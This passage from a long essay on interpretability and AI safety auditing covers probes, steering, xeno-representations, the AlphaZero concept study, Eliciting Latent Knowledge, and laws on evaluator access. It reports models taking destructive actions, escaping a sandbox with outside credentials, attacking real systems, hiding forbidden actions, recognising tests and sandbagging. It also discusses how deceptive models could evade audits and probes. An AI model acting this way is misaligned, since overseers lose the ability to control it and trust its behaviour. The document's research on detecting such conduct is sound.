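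An auditor also cannot tell from a feature's label whether strengthening or weakening the feature will reduce a behavior. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. As expected, steering away from the feature reduced the searching, because the model did the task by ordinary means. Steering toward it also strongly reduced the searching, because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness, and that the badness has more effect at high strength. If so, high activation of this feature might mean that the model is about to do something dangerous or that it is about to refuse.

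The team was less successful at finding where the behavior came from. It compared the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Features often had different effects on behavior at different points in post-training, so the team could not attribute the changes to particular internal representations. In some cases it found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behavior, which requires no interpretability.

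### Later system cards

The cards for Anthropic's later models repeat some of these findings. The Claude Mythos 5 card reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The card also reports significant test recognition and reasoning about grading, which the model does not always put into words.

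In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from very low to low. Anthropic attributed this to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. So the change came from what models had done, although Anthropic had been examining their internals for several releases.

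The latest models in this line, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards, came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. It assessed the risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations as low, drawing on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability.

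Anthropic's sandbox tests show why the company needs more than test scores. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This large drop may be a real improvement, but part of it might come from the newer model being quicker to suspect a test. One way to find out would be to suppress the model's recognition of tests while it attempts these tasks, as Anthropic did in the Mythos Preview audits.

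### How laboratories now use interpretability

The two laboratories that have published most on interpretability have changed their research goals over the past year. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (December 2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses tasks that stand in for a concrete safety goal and let researchers measure whether a method works. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's recognition that it is being tested, where simple activation steering worked better than complicated methods.

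Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months, alongside basic research into how models think and generalize.

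Auditors may learn less in future from reading what a model writes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of the reasoning an auditor wants to see happens only in its activations. The team therefore wants to improve methods that monitor activations directly and to catch misaligned reasoning that the model does not write down. AuditBench and *Pando* suggest that this will take a lot of work, since many existing white-box tools added little even when the answer was known.

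The other main use is investigating incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey reports that his team has invested heavily in finding out why. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of the situation drove its decision. Because investigators start with a known event and a complete transcript, their task is easier than that of an auditor who has to find an unknown problem.

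## Concepts that people do not have

Investigators who study a known incident still describe their findings in words they already had, such as "deception" or "suspicion of a test". The strongest form of the objection is that a more capable model may compute with concepts that no person has. The label for an internal pattern would then be missing, approximate or wrong, even if the method had located the pattern perfectly.

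In a milder version of the problem, a researcher who has never studied thermodynamics might examine a direction inside a model that monitors gas tanks. The direction tracks entropy, which roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit what we can observe about it. The researcher sees the value rise as the tanks warm up and labels the direction "temperature". But the value also rises when someone opens a valve between a tank of helium and a tank of argon, although the temperature stays the same. If the tanks are the same size and hold one mole each, heating both from 300 to 400 kelvin raises the entropy by about 7.2 joules per kelvin, and letting the gases mix raises it by about 11.5. Because the larger rise seems unrelated to temperature, the researcher may wrongly decide that the direction is polysemantic, even though it tracks a single physical quantity.

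Any physicist today could correct this label, much as Cammarata proposed "V shape" for the neuron that seemed to mix cats and cars, but nobody could have done so before physicists worked out the concept of entropy in the nineteenth century. According to the rejoinder, people reading an advanced model's internals similarly lack the concepts they would need to correct their labels.

### Words that fit the behavior but not its cause

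*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) defines a xeno-representation as a distinction that a model represents and uses but that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts. A new combination of familiar concepts does not count. For example, people can understand what a centaur is without having seen one, because they know what a horse and a person are.

Pierucci and colleagues raise a safety concern about words like "deceptive" and "self-preserving". People define these words by what an agent does, so a word can describe the behavior well without matching the variable that causes it. They suggest that this variable might combine oversight, available tools, uncertainty and progress on the task in a way that has no counterpart in human psychology.

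Suppose an agent blocks its own shutdown in the middle of a job. An evaluator calls this self-preservation and tests for it by threatening other agents of the same kind with shutdown while they are idle. None of them resists, so they pass. If the real cause was closer to "unfinished work that no one else can complete", the evaluator tested for the wrong thing. That cause can be put into English, and the evaluator could find it by varying the situation. If the cause were a xeno-representation, the evaluator would not know what to vary.

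"Evaluation awareness" may already be a mild example of a term that doesn't correspond to a single variable. Pierucci and colleagues review studies in which recognizing a test, mentioning it, and changing behavior because of it vary partly independently. They also discuss Anthropic's investigation of cybersecurity tests that accidentally gave Claude models access to real systems. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite mounting evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making it clearer to the model that this was the real internet did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic then revised its earlier interpretation and cautioned against inferring what Claude believed from its chain of thought alone. The transcripts fit the explanation that the model thought it was in a simulation, but that may not explain its behavior.

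Neither case demonstrates a xeno-representation, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge about the Claude incident. They have not found one in any model, and their examples, such as an internal state that links a proof strategy to a musical cadence, are hypothetical. Their formal argument counts the distinctions a layer could make. A layer with N possible states has 2^N possible sets of states, far more than anyone could describe. By the same count, a thermometer with 100 possible readings has about 10³⁰ sets of readings, but this does not mean it contains alien concepts. The argument does not establish which distinctions a trained model uses, which is the relevant question.

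They have a better argument about where researchers have looked. Probes need labeled examples of a human concept, and researchers usually judge automatically discovered features by whether they can name them. The literature is therefore full of familiar concepts partly because these methods favor them. There is also reason to expect human and model concepts to overlap heavily, since language models learn mostly from human writing, which Pierucci and colleagues say should make human categories prominent inside them. Training on other goals may weaken that influence. They cite experiments in which agents that learned to cooperate developed effective signals that people could not interpret, and others in which agents that started with human language drifted away from it when rewarded only for the task.

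### Studying a structure before anyone can name it

Pierucci and colleagues propose to separate identifying a structure from interpreting it. A researcher would look for an internal pattern that recurs across many contexts, check that changing it has a specific effect, and only then try to describe it in words. It becomes a candidate xeno-representation if descriptions remain poor or unstable while the pattern and its effects stay the same. Writing Z for the pattern's value and Y for some measurable result, the causal test is whether

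P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

where "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of merely observing it. The researcher should choose Z and Y on one set of data and test them on another, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size.

Evidence of this kind can be strong even when nobody knows what the pattern means. Suppose random directions change an agent's choice of tool in 10% of runs, and the researcher's hypothesis predicts that this pattern will change it in 50%. If the pattern changes the choice in six of ten runs, that result is about 1,500 times as probable under the hypothesis as it would be if the pattern were no different from a random direction. This ratio is called a Bayes factor.

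The procedure still depends on people to choose which effects to measure. In one of the paper's examples, a pattern makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter a. Hardly anyone would think to measure that, and a pattern whose effects no one measured would look inactive. If researchers find that an unnamed pattern changes which tool an agent picks, they still have to judge whether the new choice is dangerous.

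The closest thing to a precedent comes from research on smell. Researchers used a neural network to build a map of smells that predicts the receptor, brain and behavioral responses of distantly related animals to odors. People have few precise words for smells, but they can check the map against experiments. The map shows that a learned structure can be useful without being fully translated into words, though people do have some concepts for smell.

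### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The main evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's activations for concepts that people lack and then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

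AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so the researchers could find concepts by comparing the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected, without having to say what the concepts were about. They represented a concept as a vector v and scored each position as v·z, where z is the activation for that position. They then looked for the v with the smallest total size, Σ|vᵢ|, that gave the preferred line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step. For example, if z is (3, 1, 2) on the preferred line and (1, 1, 2) on a rejected one, only the first number differs, so a vector with a positive first entry and zeros elsewhere is enough. For plans that work by avoiding something, they looked for a vector that gave the preferred line a lower score.

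Most vectors found this way would represent familiar concepts or be useful in only one position, so the team filtered them. It started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of chess strength, a gap at which the stronger side is expected to score about 61%. AlphaZero had therefore probably learned the concepts in these positions late.

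The next filter tested whether a concept could be taught to a weaker network. For each concept, the researchers found example positions and chose as the student the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on the others. Students improved more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

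The last filter tested for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from grandmasters' games. In one layer, AlphaZero's positions varied along 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' along 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 would pass both filters. But the novelty test only compares games, and people may understand ideas they seldom play.

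Each of the four grandmasters held or had held a world championship title. They first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never gave them a name or description for any concept. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest individual gain was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

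In one puzzle, a grandmaster suggested a natural developing move with the bishop. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal to provoke a pawn advance that weakened Black's king. That weakness justified giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, nine points of material for six by the usual count. The researchers wrote that what this puzzle shares with another example of the same concept is perhaps not immediately clear, and that any short label would oversimplify it. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

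Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four players, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. The researchers ruled out a similar explanation for the student networks by training some of them on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. The grandmasters' gains may therefore reflect this habit of looking for strange moves as well as new concepts.

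Even a larger study would not show that every machine concept is teachable, because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn. Chess is also an unusually favorable domain. Centuries of books and games record roughly what people know, game results show whether a strange move is good, and the best players can often recognize a pattern from a handful of examples, without words. A safety auditor looking for deception has no equivalent of a game result, no collection of puzzles with trusted solutions, and no top expert to consult. AlphaZero also had no reason to mislead the players it taught, whereas an auditor must allow for a model that does.

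### Coining words for machine concepts

The grandmasters may have learned to use a concept that nobody could name, and they would need a word for it to discuss it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), the last of whom also worked on the AlphaZero study, argue that interpretability should develop new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently.

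They demonstrate this by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. Each word has its own list of numbers, like any other token, and training adjusts only those numbers. They trained one word to stand for a constraint on the length of a response and another for diversity among responses, and the model followed both when they appeared in prompts. A third stands for responses the model itself rates highly, and using it in prompts shows people what those responses are like.

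New words also guard against reading too much into a pattern. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M (M for machine), as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has identified. The same caution would apply to a feature labeled "deception".

They also answer the objection that existing words are enough because a long description can express any concept. They accept that such a description may be possible, but point out that without the word "house", people would struggle to describe one each time and could not form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it assumes that somebody already understands the concept well enough to describe it. English has no single basic word for the lighter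 blue that Russians call "goluboy", yet English speakers can see the color and learn the word quickly. The harder case is a concept that people can't grasp even when they have a word for it.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a new word lets people refer to a concept before they understand it. They expect new words to work when the concept is just beyond what the learner knows, as it was for the grandmasters. An auditor would learn sentiment_M the way people learn any word, by seeing it used and being corrected. Someone can correct a misuse of "length" by counting words, but there is no such test for a word that refers to the model's private plans. The auditor could ask the model to explain the word, but would need to trust the explanation, and models sometimes invent details when they describe their internal states.

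### The diamond and the camera

A reader can have every concept needed to ask a question and still be unable to get an honest answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem with a thought experiment. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating the vault's doors, locks and other machinery, while a camera films the room. A model called the predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People choose the actions whose predicted video looks best.

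A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the theft and the picture somewhere in its activations, but the video it outputs shows a diamond. People therefore train a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer.

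A reporter that translates the information inside the predictor into an answer would do as well in that training as one that answers with what a person who watched the video would believe.

| Situation | What people conclude | Reporter that gives what the model knows | Reporter that gives what a human would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | No | No | No |
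| Diamond stolen, picture in front of the camera | Yes | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only in the last situation, which people cannot recognize. If that situation never appears in the training data, both reporters score perfectly. If it appears with the label people would give it, training penalizes the honest reporter.

Better inspection, such as more cameras or a longer investigation with help from other AI systems, lets people check more cases. But the second reporter can then learn to imitate the better-informed investigators, and they would still miss a sufficiently subtle theft. Favoring the simpler reporter during training helps if translating is simpler than imitating a person. But translation becomes more complicated the further the predictor's concepts are from human ones, while imitating a person stays about as hard, so concepts that people lack make the problem worse. The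 question is in plain English, but the predictor might not represent the vault in terms of diamonds and rooms at all.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for worst cases, and rejected a proposal if they could describe a plausible situation in which it failed. They knew of no method that reliably rules out the dishonest reporter, but this worst-case approach does not show that ordinary training would produce it.

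Current models already show a simple form of this ambiguity. When *The Truth Was Never Gone* fitted truth probes only on compliant contexts, the probes made errors because of it. Adding deceptive examples helped only because the researchers knew which answers were true. Activation oracles are reporters in the 2021 sense, so the same doubt applies to their answers to questions nobody can check.

Christiano later proposed anomaly detection partly in response to this problem, because it does not require translating the predictor's concepts. But a detector that flags the thief's picture may also flag a harmless change, such as a new light bulb.

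### Whether a few human concepts are enough

Concepts that people lack may not matter much for assurance. An engineer who has never heard of entropy can keep a gas tank from bursting by watching a pressure gauge. Similarly, an auditor doesn't need to understand everything a model computes and can look for a short list of dangers that people have defined, such as an intention to disable a monitor. A xeno-representation unrelated to those dangers would be of only scientific interest.

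Some human concepts are apparently useful enough that a very different learner finds them too. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately recovered from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. But human concepts may not be equally readable throughout a network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a language-model-style network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. The network may have switched to concepts of its own, or it may have dropped the human ones once it had used them to choose a move. Finding a concept in an early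 layer therefore does not show that it decides the move.

The short list also requires each concept to be present in a form that a method can read, and some concepts are spread over many parts. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a language model whose activations place words along a curve according to how well they rhyme with "-ore", with "door" near one end, "car" further along and "wire" at the other end. A sparse autoencoder broke this curve into 23 features, and automated labels described them as, among other things, words beginning with "Hor", human evolutionary history, party names in legal opinions and the sides of triangles. None of the labels mentions rhyme. An auditor who searched the list for "rhyme" would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the concept, even though people have a word for it.

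If a model represented deception along a similar curve, the features on it might have labels about politeness, contracts and card games. A monitor for one of those features would cover only a small part of the curve. Goodfire found the rhyme curve with its own automated method, which it had not yet published in detail. It chose the example to show what autoencoders miss, so the example does not show how common such cases are.

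A probe can partly get around this, because the researcher supplies examples from the whole range. But a single direction cannot capture every position on a curve. Language models represent the months of the year as a loop. If the twelve months lie evenly on a circle, a direction that points at January gives January a reading of 1, July −1, and April and October 0. The probe therefore can't separate April from October, although they are as far apart in the model as January and July. Two directions would be enough to separate all the months, but the researcher has to know that the concept is a circle, or at least suspect that one direction is too few.

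Curved concepts also complicate interventions. Goodfire trained a small network to predict images of a car on a hill, and found that the car's position lay along a curve in the network's activations. When the researchers moved the activation along the curve, the car moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, the output became garbled or the car jumped. So an auditor who pushes a model along a straight "deception" direction and sees nonsense or no effect has not ruled out that deception plays a part in the model's behavior.

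These difficulties concern concepts that people have, and better methods might overcome them. The short list has a different weakness if no human concept matches the cause of a dangerous action. Suppose an auditor finds a good direction for deception and suppresses it, but the model still misleads its users. The auditor then knows that something else is at least partly responsible, and could find an internal pattern that predicts the behavior by using the procedure that Pierucci and colleagues propose. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever that pattern appeared, even if nobody had a name for it.

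That works because people can recognize the result as deception, as they can recognize an empty vault when the camera is working. They need a name for the harm but not for its cause. If people couldn't recognize the consequences of a model's action as harmful, they would have no reason to search for the cause. The auditor would be like the vault's owner in the last row of the table, who sees a picture that looks right.

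## From internal evidence to a safety claim

A developer that wants to release a model has to turn its readings of the model's internals into a claim that other people can rely on. The developer may claim that the model contains something, such as a representation of being tested, or lacks something, such as a hidden objective. Release decisions depend mainly on claims of absence, which are much harder to support.

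### Presence and absence

A single good finding can show that a model represents something. Suppose a probe distinguishes tests from ordinary use on new prompts, and moving the activation along the probe's direction changes the model's behavior as predicted. The model then represents something close to that distinction, even if no one understands much of the rest of the network. Critics may dispute the label, but the finding identifies the specific direction in question.

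Finding no hidden objective is evidence that none exists only if the search would have found one. The search could miss an objective that depends on a layer nobody read, that a sparse autoencoder never learned a feature for, or that no prompt in the audit activated. For example, the probe almost never fired when the Bird Labs model spoke to free customers, although the same model was misleading enterprise customers.

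One ambitious plan, which Nanda has called enumerative safety, is to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, argues that this cannot work because danger is not a property of single features. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may show only that the model can recognize a gun. A model's awareness of its own situation does matter for safety, but it may consist of ordinary features for the date, the location and the user's needs, and removing those would make the model less useful. An auditor would therefore have to check combinations of features. A layer with 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triples. According to the essay, some of its claims are stated too strongly to provoke discussion, but this is one of the most certain.

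Even a complete list of what a model represents could miss the danger. The essay quotes Evan Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception during an audit, just as a factory cleaning robot need not have a plan for what to do in a jungle. The model may follow its overseers because that is a good general strategy for gaining influence, and work out what to do without them only when the chance arises, so an earlier audit would find no plan. A search for hostile intentions would also miss a system that does harm while trying to help.

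The absence of strategic lies can be easier to establish by searching for something broader, such as the knowing falsehoods that Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect. If a detector that catches every knowing falsehood never fired, that would rule out strategic lies too. But it would have to work in every situation, which current lie detectors do not, and a model can also mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them.

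### One layer among several

In May 2025, Nanda argued that no foreseeable method would make absence claims about a superintelligent system highly reliable. He had previously believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get such reliability, because a deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its own computation. On that view, people must read the computation to know whether the system is safe. Nanda first presented his argument as a response to Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability, then corrected himself because Amodei had not explicitly made so strong a claim.

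Nanda's main complaint was that this reasoning treats the flaws of behavioral tests as fatal but assumes that the flaws of interpretability are temporary. Researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing, so they judge their progress by indirect measures of varying quality. Models also seem to contain a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guessed that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but said he couldn't be sure. He also asked how much of a model people would have to understand before they could say that it contains no mechanism for deception, and whether 99% would be enough. He thought that finding such a mechanism would be informative, but that failing to find one would be only weak evidence that none exists.

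He suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance that the safeguards stop a catastrophe. He expected no method to reach that, so he proposed combining several imperfect ones, as in the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. If two safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous cases and their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. Interpretability can therefore be worth having even if it is no more accurate than a behavioral test, provided it fails on different cases.

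Because probes take little compute, Nanda would use them as a first filter on everyday traffic and keep slower methods for evaluations before release. Researchers could also use internals to improve a behavioral test, for instance by steering the model to suppress its representation of being tested. They could look there for possible explanations of strange behavior too, and then confirm them in other ways.

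Many of the replies agreed with him, though some thought he still expected too much from one layer or another. One researcher who works on AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it is hostile, doubted that the chain of thought would remain readable in the models that matter most. The researcher added that after finding a deceptive model, a laboratory might still have to convince outsiders of what it had found, or use the model safely anyway, and interpretability does not obviously help with either.

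Two other replies defended the special role of internals. One argued that companies train models heavily to sound friendly and cooperative but usually do much less to shape their activations, so in commercial models the activations may be less distorted evidence than the outputs. Academic experiments could understate this advantage because their models have had less of this training. The other reply made the same logical point as Santos-Grueiro's theorem and concluded that internal evidence is required for some threats, not just an extra layer. It also asked that every safety proposal list the threats it does not cover. Neither reply conflicts with Nanda's conclusion, because evidence can be necessary and still be unreliable.

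A more hopeful suggestion was to run only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Others answered that published explanations usually recover far less than that, even for the tiny parts of models they cover. A reconstruction built from named features can also carry unnoticed information in the exact strengths of those features, so researchers could have names for nearly everything the model computes without knowing all the information that passes through it.

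### Combining a test with a probe

How much a probe adds to a behavioral test depends on the share of bad models it catches, which is very hard to measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 models like the one under review have a hidden objective, a prior probability of 10%. The behavioral test passes 99% of clean models and 90% of bad ones, which can often detect that they are being tested. An auditor then applies a probe for hidden objectives to the models that passed. The probe flags 5% of the clean models. It flags 60% of the bad ones if its concept matches their objective, but only 10% if it doesn't.

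| Evidence so far | Bad models left | Clean models left | Chance that the model is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Passed the test | 90 | 891 | 9.2% |
| Passed, probe silent, concept fits | 36 | 846 | 4.1% |
| Passed, probe silent, concept misses | 81 | 846 | 8.7% |
| Passed, probe fires, concept fits | 54 | 45 | 55% |
| Passed, probe fires, concept misses | 9 | 45 | 17% |

Passing the test hardly changes the estimated risk, because most of the bad models pass too. A silent probe more than halves the remaining risk if its concept fits but barely reduces it if the concept doesn't fit, and the auditor can't tell from the silence which is the case. If the auditor thinks the two cases are equally likely, the probe is silent on 65% of bad models on average, and the estimated risk is 6.5%. Doubt about the concept therefore cuts the probe's benefit by about half.

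An alarm changes the estimate much more than silence does. If the concept fits, an alarm raises the estimate from 9.2% to 55%, which is more than enough reason to investigate. The estimate also depends on the 10% prior. Where bad models are much rarer, most alarms are false, as with deceptive messages in everyday traffic.

These figures assume that the two checks are independent given whether a model is bad, so a bad model that passes the test is no more likely to keep the probe silent than one that fails it. That is doubtful, because whatever helps a model conceal its objective in a test may also make the objective harder to detect inside it. If a probe with a concept that fits were silent on 80% of the bad models that had passed the test, instead of 40%, the estimate after a silent probe would be 7.8%. Nanda's case for layers depends on the same assumption, so researchers would have to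 measure how often a probe and a test fail on the same models.

Detectors of internal states can also be evaded.

To reduce the chance of a hidden objective to 1% after a model passes its test and a probe flags nothing, an auditor would need a probe that misses no more than 9.5% of models with hidden objectives. For a 0.1% chance, the probe could miss no more than about 0.9%. To show with 95% confidence that a probe meets the 0.9% limit, researchers would need to try it on about 320 models with known hidden objectives without a miss, and AuditBench has 56. The 320 models would also need to resemble real cases, and models with planted objectives may not.

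### What laws ask for and what outsiders can check

Governments have begun to ask developers for assurance about such properties. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), of Lexsi Labs, argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioral tests cannot provide it. They accept that these tests are enough for claims about bias, robustness within set limits, and the presence of a capability. But they consider internal evidence necessary for claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

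They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the step from what was measured to what was claimed. A fragile claim may still be true, but people treat it as better supported than it is.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but it sets no standard of accuracy for the interpretation and no way to check it. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a developer could meet a loose reading of this requirement with pictures that highlight parts of the input, which would not justify any strong claim about the model's reasoning. California's SB 53 requires developers to report on catastrophic risk and give prompt notice of critical incidents. Its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have required a safety determination by a third party.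 Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and a questionnaire, comes out best in their survey because it is mostly limited to properties that outsiders can test.

Seth and Sankarapu compare 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks on a five-step scale of access adapted from Casper and colleagues. The steps are querying the model, reading documentation about it, seeing some internals such as activations, seeing everything including weights and training data, and having access backed by state authority. They define each instrument's audit gap as the difference between the access that its accepted evidence requires and the access that independent evaluators routinely have. By their coding, evaluators lack enough access for at least one claim in each of the seven main cases.

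This coding is Seth and Sankarapu's own judgment. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the text of the law and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their definition also does not quite fit SB 53, their most important example. SB 53 accepts the developer's own tests and documents as evidence, and neither requires access to internals. They give it their worst rating because this evidence cannot establish the claims, so the gap is more between claims and evidence than between two levels of access. They also concede that some of these laws may work this way on purpose. Regulators in other fields often require a careful, documented process without trying to verify the outcome, because verification is impossible. The argument is therefore strongest against any law or company that describes the result of such a process as proof that a danger is absent.

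Their remedy is to add three kinds of internal evidence to the tests that outside evaluators already run by agreement with developers. For a claim such as "the model refuses detailed help with making biological weapons", the developer would supply

- a probe that predicts from activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal,
- an intervention that identifies components without which refusals become much rarer,
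- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit appeared during safety training and was not there before.

An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, and the intervention would need to change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The evaluator would try to reproduce each result within a fixed computing budget, inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that keeps the weights secret. It would publish the outcome even if the results did not hold up. Seth and Sankarapu think evaluators could already do this with probes and smaller interventions on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet with full interventions on the largest models.

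This is a sensible way to check a claim of presence, such as "the model reliably refuses." But the protocol excludes claims that evaluators cannot decide on a set of held-out examples, so it leaves out hidden objectives, which the paper gives as the main reason for needing internal evidence. The minimum AUROC is also a problem because Seth and Sankarapu based it partly on the 2025 deception probe, which ranked examples much less accurately when Cooney and colleagues tried it on planted lies.

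Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge the larger limit that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap on its own. They consider the most serious objection to be that their approach might replace fragile behavioral assurance with fragile internal assurance. They answer that three different lines of evidence are harder to get wrong together than one. If the pilot fails, they would have governments narrow the claims they ask for instead of accepting weaker proof.

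### Access for outside evaluators

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the organization AVERI, makes a practical case for giving outsiders more than chat access to models. Apollo Research tests models for deception before their developers release them, so it would benefit from the access it asks for. The paper's most direct evidence comes from a project with OpenAI on its model o3. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from o3's chain of thought, its rate of covert actions (rule-breaking that it hid) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This experiment requires editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary users cannot do.

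Apollo Research asks developers to give outside evaluators raw chains of thought, activations, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and permission to fine-tune. It says a developer that uses steering to make its model less aware of tests should let outsiders do the same. It also wants outsiders to get whatever a developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already counts activations and gradients, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators. Apollo Research wants governments to make similar access the standard for outsiders, and suggests isolated testing environments to protect trade secrets.

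Much of this access is useful even if nobody interprets the model's activations. Evaluators can edit a chain of thought, fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards, and then measure its behavior. Taylor and colleagues restored their sandbaggers' hidden abilities in the same way. Steering depends more on human concepts, because someone has to find a direction that represents being tested and decide that it is the right one. The case for deeper access is therefore stronger than the case for trusting people's interpretations of a model's internals.

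Readers of an evaluation also need to know what access the evaluators had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models for how fully each described the circumstances of the evaluation, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a full account. The average score for access and resources was 0.35. Thirteen reports gave no information on this, and none gave a full account. If one of those thirteen reported no sign of deception, a reader could not tell whether the evaluators had searched the activations or only chatted with the model. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025, before arrangements like OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire.

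### What explanation tools taught ethics auditors

Auditors of earlier AI systems tried to base assurance on explanations of a model's decisions. For image classifiers, they favored saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds by destroying what the classifier had learned and checking whether the map changed.

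"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested maps that are meant to explain what a network has learned. One test replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. Another shuffled the training labels, so that the network could only memorize them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases. Maps made from simple gradients did change, but two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, produced almost the same pictures after the weights were randomized. Those pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any learning.

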